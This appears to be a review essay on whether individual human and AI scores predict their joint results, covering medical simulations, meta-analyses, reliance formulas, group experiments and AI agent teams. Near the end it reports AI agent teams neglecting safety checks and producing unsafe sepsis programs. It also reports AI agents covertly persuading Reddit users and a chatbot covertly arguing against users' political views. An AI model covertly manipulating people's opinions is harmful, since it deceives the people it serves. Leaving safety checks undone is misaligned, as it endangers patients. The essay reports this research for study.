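Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations using their medical scenarios, with one language model acting as the patient and consulting another model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

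A simulator that overestimates everyone's performance could still be useful if simulated patients did worse on the scenarios that real people find hard. The researchers tested this by fitting lines that related real people's scores to simulated patients' scores across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people also scored ten points higher on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. They were about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, so those simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

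Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real conversations. They trained GPT-4o to write and answer as the participants had, using the conversations about 237 of their questions, and kept the other 159 for testing. The table shows how well three methods predicted joint accuracy on the test questions.

| Correlation with real joint accuracy | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
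|---|---|---|
| AI alone, free-answer test | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator was a worse predictor than testing the AI alone, because it couldn't reproduce human mistakes. Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. For Llama-3.1-8b, however, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than the free-answer test's, at 0.65 compared with 0.61. Its predictions for a single question were still wrong by 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

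A newer method supports the same conclusion. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that existing simulators fail to match the success rates and failure patterns of real users working with the same AI. Its method turns recorded sessions into numerical profiles of users, then into instructions for a language model. Simulators built this way came closer to the real success rates, overall and for particular combinations of user and task. The profiles came mostly from customer support, but they also worked for maths tutoring and document writing. This makes it more plausible that developers can reuse what they learn from one group of users, though they still need recordings of real people to start.

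### What newer models change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and *ChatBench* also used models from that year. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages in these studies are a poor guide to what people achieve with AI now. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using them would also do better.

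The answer probably differs between the two points at which users missed the correct diagnosis. A model that asks good questions can make up for a vague first message. It can do less when a user sees the right suggestion and ignores it, although offering one well-explained conclusion instead of several possibilities may help there too.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is the closest later parallel. Between April and July 2025, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short medical cases. They guessed the diagnosis and the urgency unaided, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and then answered again. The team also tested four AI models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. This design provides all the data needed to check whether the results of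 people and AI working separately predict their combined result, but the registry entry doesn't report any results.

Other recent work tests newer models without human users and finds that even the AI's solo score depends on how the AI is tested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared an exam-style format with messages written as a patient would write them, using 17 medical scenarios. Five models averaged 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in the other. The models also received different background instructions in each format, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecaster who combines a person's score with an AI's score must first choose which AI score to use.

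The details users mention can matter as much as their phrasing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these messages made the odds that the AI changed its advice about urgency almost 12 times as high, and the changes were mostly toward less urgent care.

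### Averages from hundreds of experiments

Two experiments can't show what usually happens, however large they are. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. It covers 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers and a second AI system checked samples of the work.

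The meta-analysis measures two effects separately. *Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either people or AI alone. When a weak chess player uses a strong chess program, the pair shows augmentation if it plays better than the player alone, but shows synergy only if it also plays better than the program alone.

Studies measure performance in different units, such as minutes, marks or percentages, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a standard one called Hedges' g. This is roughly

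g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for studies with few participants. When g is 0.5, the pair does better by half of the typical spread between participants.

Across 1,955 such results, or *effect sizes*, average augmentation was 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Average synergy was −0.35, so on average the pairs did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The synergy figure is less certain because only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. When eight unusual experiments were removed, average synergy rose to −0.20. Synergy is also slightly underestimated when a person and an AI are about equally good, because the higher scorer in the experiment probably had some luck.

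These averages were fairly predictable. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered mostly older, non-generative AI, found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. The studies in the two analyses hardly overlap. A forecast that the new averages would equal the old ones would have been right about both directions and wrong by only 0.11 and 0.12 about the sizes, which is a good pattern forecast across a large change in technology.

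It doesn't follow that anyone can foresee the result of a single application. The uncertainty about average augmentation is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61, but this interval describes the average and not the spread of results around it. The relevant measure of disagreement between studies is *heterogeneity*, written I². It is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between the studies, as opposed to the luck of who took part:

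I² = (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + variance from sampling)

I² was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so almost all of the disagreement between the studies' results would remain even if every study had recruited a very large number of people.

Because I² is a share, it doesn't directly give the range of effects to expect. Suppose a typical study compares 50 people with AI and 50 without, which gives a sampling error of about 0.2. An I² of 92.9% then implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.72. If they follow a bell curve around 0.53, 95% of them lie between about −0.9 and 1.9, and people do worse with AI in nearly a quarter of applications. The real studies vary in size, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that the effect in the next case can be very uncertain even when the average is known accurately.

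Knowing how well the person and the AI each score alone narrows the range of likely combined scores. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people gained much more from AI when it was better than they were. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The average gain over people working alone may also be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits.

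### Gains and losses that cancel

Reliable forecasts for each part of a job may not be enough to predict how the finished product will perform. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), 2,234 participants designed advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and others with an AI agent. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images.

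Compared with pairs of people, people working with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, with text that independent raters judged to be better, but the pairs produced better images. The researchers then showed the ads to users of the social network X about 4.9 million times. Users clicked more on ads with better text and spent longer reading them. Better images seemed to lower the cost of each click, though the effect was not statistically significant. Overall, the ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

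Predicting how well the ads would do overall required knowing AI's effects on both the copy and the images, and roughly how much readers care about each. A forecaster who knew only that AI writes good copy would have predicted more successful ads, while one who knew only about the images would have predicted less successful ones. Someone with no information might have guessed "no difference" and been about right by luck.

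The AI teams produced many more ads per worker, which is also a total outcome. Whether AI "helped" therefore depends on whether the client pays per ad or per click. Ju and Aral compared teams of one person and one AI with teams of two people, not with an AI working alone, so their comparison does not measure synergy.

They also found that people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, more of them instructions and plans, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. People with human partners sent more friendly and emotional messages. A record of how someone works alone or with colleagues may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will work with an AI. The AI teams' ads also resembled one another more, which matters to a client who wants a varied campaign.

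### Who does well with an AI

Results may differ between studies partly because the participants differ. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that medical students benefited greatly from AI, unlike the members of the public whom Bean and colleagues tested. The researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model, 34 in each group. Students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, while none of the others were.

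The two experiments used different cases and scored the answers differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. But students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, and the untrained users went wrong at these two steps.

Training may not be the only characteristic that matters. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which students and other adults in Berkeley forecast real events, such as economic and political developments. Some had access to one of four language models and some did not. Ming scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that then happens scores 4, and a forecast of 50% scores 25 whatever happens.

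People without AI had an average error of 14.7, and the models alone averaged about 5.5. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, so as a group they hardly improved on the people without it. But this average conceals very different results. Ming sorted these forecasters by how they had used the model:

| How people used the model | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
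| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Went back and forth with it, questioning both sides | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Those who argued with the model did better than any of the four models alone.

Among people without AI, those who scored higher on reasoning tests forecast better. Among people with AI, general cognitive ability had a correlation of only −0.10 with error, where a negative correlation means that people with more of a trait made smaller errors. The correlation was −0.32 for skill at seeing things from another person's point of view, and about −0.25 each for curiosity and intellectual humility. If these results hold up, test scores alone would not be enough to identify the people who work best with an AI.

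The pilot is too small to establish that taking another's perspective matters more than cognitive ability. With 42 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3. Even a real correlation of −0.32 would explain only about 10% of the variance in error. Ming also tested several traits, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The nine best forecasters scored higher on the reasoning tests than the other people with AI, although the differences in humility and curiosity were larger.

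Ming also assigned people to groups after the event, and the style a person adopted was closely tied to their personality, so the study can't separate the effect of the style from that of the person. Participants entered their own forecasts but worked in teams of three, and forecasts from teammates who have discussed a question are not independent. The nine people in the most successful group could have come from as few as three teams. Their average error was 3.8, slightly worse than the 3.5 of the betting market used for comparison, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding the market.

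Ming plans a larger study that will, where possible, assign people to different ways of working with the AI. If people told to question the model do as well as those who did so spontaneously, a forecaster could predict much of the joint result from the instructions, without measuring anyone's personality.

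## Calculating the joint result from its parts

When people worked with an AI, the person's and the AI's separate scores predicted their joint score poorly. A short calculation shows what information the separate scores leave out.

### A question with two options

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Multiplying these rates gives four kinds of question:

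- both are right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- only the person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%
- only the AI is right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%
- neither is right: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice. If the person always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, only the 38% of questions on which they disagree are still open:

joint accuracy = 0.56 + 0.14k + 0.24s

Here k is the chance that the person keeps their own right answer when the AI is wrong, and s is the chance that they switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Together, k and s describe the person's *reliance*, which is how often the person adopts the AI's answer and whether they do so more often when the AI is right.

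A person who resolves every disagreement with the AI wrongly scores 56%, and one who resolves them all correctly scores 94%. With k = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the result is 83.6%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. The separate scores set the bounds, and where the result falls between them depends on the person's reliance on the AI.

The joint result depends on when people switch to the AI's answer as well as how often. The person in this example switches in about 65% of disagreements. Someone who switched just as often but at random would score only 76.5%, and no rate of random switching can raise the score above the AI's 80%.

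Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If agreed answers always stand, the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone exactly when two conditions hold. The person must overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly (here 8.4% of questions against 4.8%), and switching must correct more errors than it introduces (19.2% against 5.6%).

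This information is still needed even when we know how confident each side is. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated probabilities into one answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two sides, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same side.

### Borrowing the rates from another task

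Measuring k and s requires watching people use the AI, and anyone doing that could count the right answers directly. The formula is therefore useful for forecasting only if the rates carry over to new situations.

Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven clinical studies that allow a rough test. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The forecasts below apply k and s from the first task to the other six. The other inputs to each forecast are the clinicians' and the AI's separate results on the same cases.

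| Task | Kept own right answer (k) | Switched to AI's right answer (s) | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding (endoscopy) | 85% | 37% | – | 77.9% |
| Bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 85% | 34% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| Colitis (endoscopy) | 78% | 34% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Heart rhythms | 86% | 41% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Colorectal lesions | 64% | 77% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Knee scans | 91% | 16% | 80.8% | 77.3% |
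| Spinal X-rays | 90% | 81% | 82.1% | 88.2% |

The first three tasks came from one large project, and the borrowed rates gave forecasts within about half a point. Errors for the other four studies ranged from about 1 to 6 points. The colorectal forecast was fairly close partly because two errors happened to offset each other. Those clinicians kept fewer of their own right answers than the borrowed rates implied, but accepted more of the AI's.

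The assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it also failed in the X-ray study. When the doctor and the AI had both been wrong, the doctor changed to the right answer in 10 of 14 cases. When both had been right, the doctor changed to a wrong answer in 16 of 177. The 94% in the example is therefore not a strict upper limit for real people, who may change their answers even when the AI agrees.

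### Shared mistakes

Assuming that errors are independent is a poor default, though it makes the arithmetic easy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting events. A person and an AI may also find the same questions hard.

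If r is the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, the chance that both are wrong becomes

0.06 + r × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06 + 0.183r

The other three shares follow, because the person must still be right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

| Error correlation | Both right | Only person right | Only AI right | Neither right | Possible joint accuracy | With k = 0.6, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
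| −0.33 (lowest possible) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50–100% | 86.0% |
| 0 | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% | 56–94% | 83.6% |
| 0.3 | 61.5% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 61.5–88.5% | 81.4% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70–80% | 78.0% |

Correlation makes the joint result easier to predict because it narrows the range of possible results, but it also lowers the best possible result. In the last row, the AI is right whenever the person is, so the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes. Someone who switches at random gets the same score in every row, since correlation only reduces the benefit of good judgement.

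*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine a person's answer with an AI's, using how confident each is. According to its main theorem, such a rule can outperform both members if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain threshold. Above it, most disagreements are cases where both are unsure, so confidence no longer shows who is right. The theorem doesn't cover discussions in which the two work out a new answer.

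Tests of the theory merged recorded answers from people and AI models on two sets of images. Predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.94 across 4,000 pairs on one set and 0.91 across 500 pairs on the other. The predictions were off by an average of 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. Pairs below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. A model that used only the two members' separate accuracies fitted the data much worse.

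The exact formulas are less convincing than these tests. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, the paper's general formula gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper describes this formula as exact only near 50% accuracy. Its formula for the best possible team accuracy gives about 95% for the pair in the example with independent errors, which is more than the 94% they would get by resolving every disagreement correctly.

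People often don't know how good an AI is at a new task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person who doesn't know this can still be sure of benefiting from the AI's forecasts. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, a cautious way of using it is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough and the person's own forecasts are noisy enough.

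They found positive correlations on both of their datasets, 0.963 for questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and 0.216 for predicting the results of social-science experiments. The first figure is probably inflated, like Spiro's 0.77, because both errors are measured from the same outcome. They also tried prompts that told the model, for example, to look for what people had missed, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

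### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor and an AI that examine the same X-ray share evidence. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the doctor counts that evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate how much this mistake worsens a person's estimate of a number. In their model, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it, and someone who correctly accounts for the overlap can never do worse with the AI than alone.

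For someone who ignores the overlap, the expected squared error is

1/T + 2λA/T², where T = B + H + A

B, H and A measure the strength of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. (Strength here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.) The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. On their own, the person has an expected error of 1/(B + H) and the AI 1/(B + A). Suppose B and H are both 1 and the overlap is two-thirds:

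| Strength of AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 |

The weakest AI slightly lowers the person's performance, the middle one produces synergy, and the strongest does better without the person. A weak AI lowers the person's performance only if the overlap is more than one-half.

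In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapted the model to two-option questions, added a weight for trust and fitted it to data from *ChatBench*. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, and joint accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. A simulated rule that followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements raised joint accuracy to 87.7%.

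People relied on the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b in nearly the same way. About 93% of the difference between the gains from the two models came from how often the people and the AIs were right. This suggests that reliance measured with one AI can help predict results with another. But the analysis left out the 24% of cases in which the AI gave no definite answer, which was a common problem in the conversations that went wrong.

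The overlap was also hard to measure. The estimate for GPT-4o was 0.48 with one method and 0.07 with another, and the two methods gave different results for which AI overlapped more with people. The two estimates of trust were much closer, at 0.29 and 0.25.

### Information the person lacks

Another approach is to measure directly what an AI could add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define *complementary information* as the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from seeing the AI's predictions as well as the person's decisions. They calculated it for four tasks in an existing dataset of 1,088 people and compared it with how much people's squared error actually fell:

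| Task | Complementary information | Actual fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The measure ranked the top two tasks correctly and the bottom two in the wrong order. Four tasks are too few to show how well it predicts improvement in general.

The same researchers also had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers hid from participants. This AI offered more than twice as much complementary information, measured in percentage error, but it helped people only slightly more. It reduced their errors by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other AI. When the screen highlighted where the AI had information the person lacked, the reductions were 6.94 points for the first AI and 5.31 for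 the other, so the joint result also depended on how the screen presented the AI's advice.

### When the numbers stop applying

These calculations work best when the task has a fixed set of answers, the human and AI answers are always combined in the same way, and someone has measured how correlated their errors are and how much people rely on the AI. The image tests came close to meeting these conditions because a rule combined the answers, so reliance could not change.

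People, by contrast, learn. Suppose the person in the first example gradually checks the AI less and less, so that k falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and s rises from 0.8 to 0.95. With independent errors, joint accuracy falls only from 83.6% to 81.6%. A company that tracked only joint accuracy might not notice that its users were catching far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Amin and colleagues leave such learning to future work.

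Replacing the AI also changes the joint result. If a new AI is 90% accurate and reliance stays the same, the pair scores 88.8%, which is better than with the old AI but worse than the new AI alone. If users distrust the new version, so that k rises to 0.8 and s falls to 0.5, joint accuracy drops to 82.1%, lower than with the old AI.

It is not safe to assume that people's reliance on an AI will stay the same after an update. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) models people as relying on an AI more when it agrees with them more often. Under this assumption, an update that changed how often the AI agreed with people would change their reliance, even if nobody announced it. Kong and colleagues found that reliance was stable, but this is only partial evidence against such a change, because each participant used the same AI throughout.

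Open-ended tasks pose a different problem, because an advertisement or an essay is not simply right or wrong, and a conversation can produce an answer that neither the person nor the AI would have given alone. Even when a task has right answers, the AI's accuracy may depend on what the user types, as it did in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. A single figure, like the 80% in the example, would then not describe that accuracy.

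## Experiments on groups in which people and AI influence each other

Formulas for one person and one AI leave out how people in larger groups copy, avoid and argue with one another. Because of these interactions, an AI's effect on a group can't be calculated by multiplying its effect on each person by the number of people, even if that effect is known exactly. Researchers have started identical groups from the same point to see whether they end up in the same place, and have checked whether effects on individuals add up to the effect on the group.

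### Eight histories of one music chart

A society has only one history, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. To address this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*).

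The researchers ran the experiment twice. Each time, they randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned about 700 others to each of eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The site had no AI, but the download counts worked somewhat like a simple recommendation system, because each visitor's choices changed what the next one saw.

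The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world. They measured its unpredictability by the average difference in that share between two worlds:

u = average of |mⱼ − mₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Here mⱼ is the song's share of downloads in world j. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, the difference for that pair is four percentage points. In the first experiment, each world had about 830 downloads, so an average song's share would typically differ by about half a percentage point between two worlds by chance, even if nobody influenced anyone. To measure this chance variation directly, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

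In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves of the independent group did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by that group's choices. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a hit could be modest or enormous.

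In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than in the independent group. A forecaster could have predicted that social influence would produce bigger hits and that the hits would tend to be better songs, but not which songs they would be.

The layout of the page also affected the results. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, and inequality and unpredictability increased. The layout may not explain all of the increase, because the second experiment attracted different visitors (74% were female, up from 36%), though the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

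More visitors would probably not have made the worlds more alike. The researchers found that unpredictability stayed fairly stable as people arrived, which fits the rule that when people's choices are correlated, the total remains uncertain however large the group is.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this unpredictability. Their conclusion is convincing for a forecaster who must predict the outcome before the site opens, knowing only how good the songs are and what kind of people will come. It doesn't rule out prediction by someone who knows the order in which visitors will arrive and how each will react, though no real forecaster has that information.

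Forecasts can be much more accurate if they are made after the first choices are known. Suppose a site has two equally good songs with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*. Before the first visitor, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so there is no basis for predicting one over another. But if 60 of the first 100 visitors choose song A, it will very probably end up with between 50% and 69% of downloads, however many people follow. Real visitors also respond to quality, so the urn exaggerates the role of luck, but it shows how an outcome can be unpredictable at the start and largely settled soon afterwards.

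### Bots that help by making mistakes

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed simple computer programs, or bots, among people. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions, each with a network of 20 positions. Participants each chose green, orange or purple and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and participants' pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded. In most sessions, bots filled three of the 20 positions.

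Groups often got stuck. A player with one green, one orange and one purple neighbour clashes with one of them whatever colour they choose. To solve the puzzle, a player may have to choose a colour that temporarily creates more clashes, so that others change colour too.

Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour that reduced its clashes with its neighbours, if such a colour existed. Some bots always did this, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or in random positions. They ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of randomness and position.

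The bots clearly helped only when they had 10% randomness and the best-connected positions in the network. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 puzzles, with a median time of 103.1 seconds. Groups of people alone solved 20 of 30, with a median of 232.4 seconds, so the bots cut the median time by 55.6%. Bots with the same 10% randomness made no clear difference at the edge of the network.

The result could partly be luck. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 1.5% of single comparisons, but the chance of at least one in nine comparisons is roughly 13%. However, a joint test of all the groups also found differences that chance would rarely produce. The researchers then repeated the successful combination with 340 new participants who knew they were playing with bots, and the solution times were similar.

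Testing the bots alone would have been misleading, because the bots that never moved at random looked best when judged by their own clashes. In central positions, these bots reduced the number of clashes, but their human neighbours also became less random, and the clashes that nobody could resolve lasted longer. Bots with 30% randomness shortened those deadlocks but caused more clashes overall. Only bots with 10% randomness improved both measures, and they reduced deadlocks even between people with no direct link to a bot. Participants' opinions would also have been a poor guide, because people were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots behaved more randomly.

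In the sessions without bots, however, groups did best when their best-connected members sometimes chose a colour that created more clashes. Someone who had studied only those sessions might have guessed which bots would help, but not how much they would help.

Shirado and Christakis (2020) report in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* that a single simple bot can make people cooperate more by changing who is connected to whom, even if they know it is a bot.

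Unlike these bots, language models can talk. Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly placed some among users of the online forum Reddit, in a field experiment that they discontinued. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics that the AI agents used. An experiment in a live forum is more realistic than a colour puzzle, but researchers see only one course of events, so they can't tell whether an identical forum would have reacted in the same way.

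### When AI agents work as a team

People increasingly give work to several AI agents at once. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's behaviour predicts that of a team whose agents all run on the same model. No people took part, so the experiment covers only the AI side of a combined system.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals. In another task, they built a news recommender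 and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers. The table shows how much worse the teams' programs were on safety than a single agent's. For sepsis, safety means the share of cases caught, and for news it means the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
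|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator who knew how a single agent behaved and how a team behaved on one task would still have poorly predicted how a team behaved on the other.

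Much of the sepsis gap came from what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or fix it when they did notice. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, a single agent's average advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4.

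So someone who can read the agents' messages may be able to explain a result that separate tests of each agent would not have predicted. But another AI model labelled the behaviours, and it was given the outcome of each run. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, but having this information may still have made the link look stronger. The three behaviours also explained the gap less well for the news recommender.

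Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective measures were making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and having the manager write down the safety requirements. With both measures, the teams were about as safe as a single agent in most cases. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a team divides responsibility as well as which model it uses.

### A separate agent for each user

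The agents in these teams shared a task, but many agents will work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each simulated user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve every user. The separate agents all drew on one limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The users were scripts written with the help of language models, so this experiment involved no real people either.

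The table shows results for two models in three of the four settings. For the budget and the software queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to give up a slot got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
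|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

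Unlike the opponents in Foster and Young's theorem, these users could all have gained from a compromise, and each request was within a single agent's abilities. The agents mostly failed for ordinary reasons. In the computing-budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

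The effect of letting agents exchange messages depended on the setting. Without messages, Opus 5 agents' result with the computing budget fell from 30% to 7%. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, they succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 70% with them.

Small changes to the rules had large effects too. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 then rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Real users might also change the results, for instance by complaining when another person's agent cancels their job.

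A smaller experiment shows why averages over agents can mislead. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to spread their requests over two resources, A and B. A group finished all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, they tended to act alike. Of 24 groups, 17 sent every request to A and finished six jobs, while the other seven sent almost none to A and finished two to four. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine of the groups finished all eight jobs, even though the total number of requests to A hardly changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216.

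### Does persuasion add up?

A chatbot that nudges someone's opinion a little each week might move it a long way over a year. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

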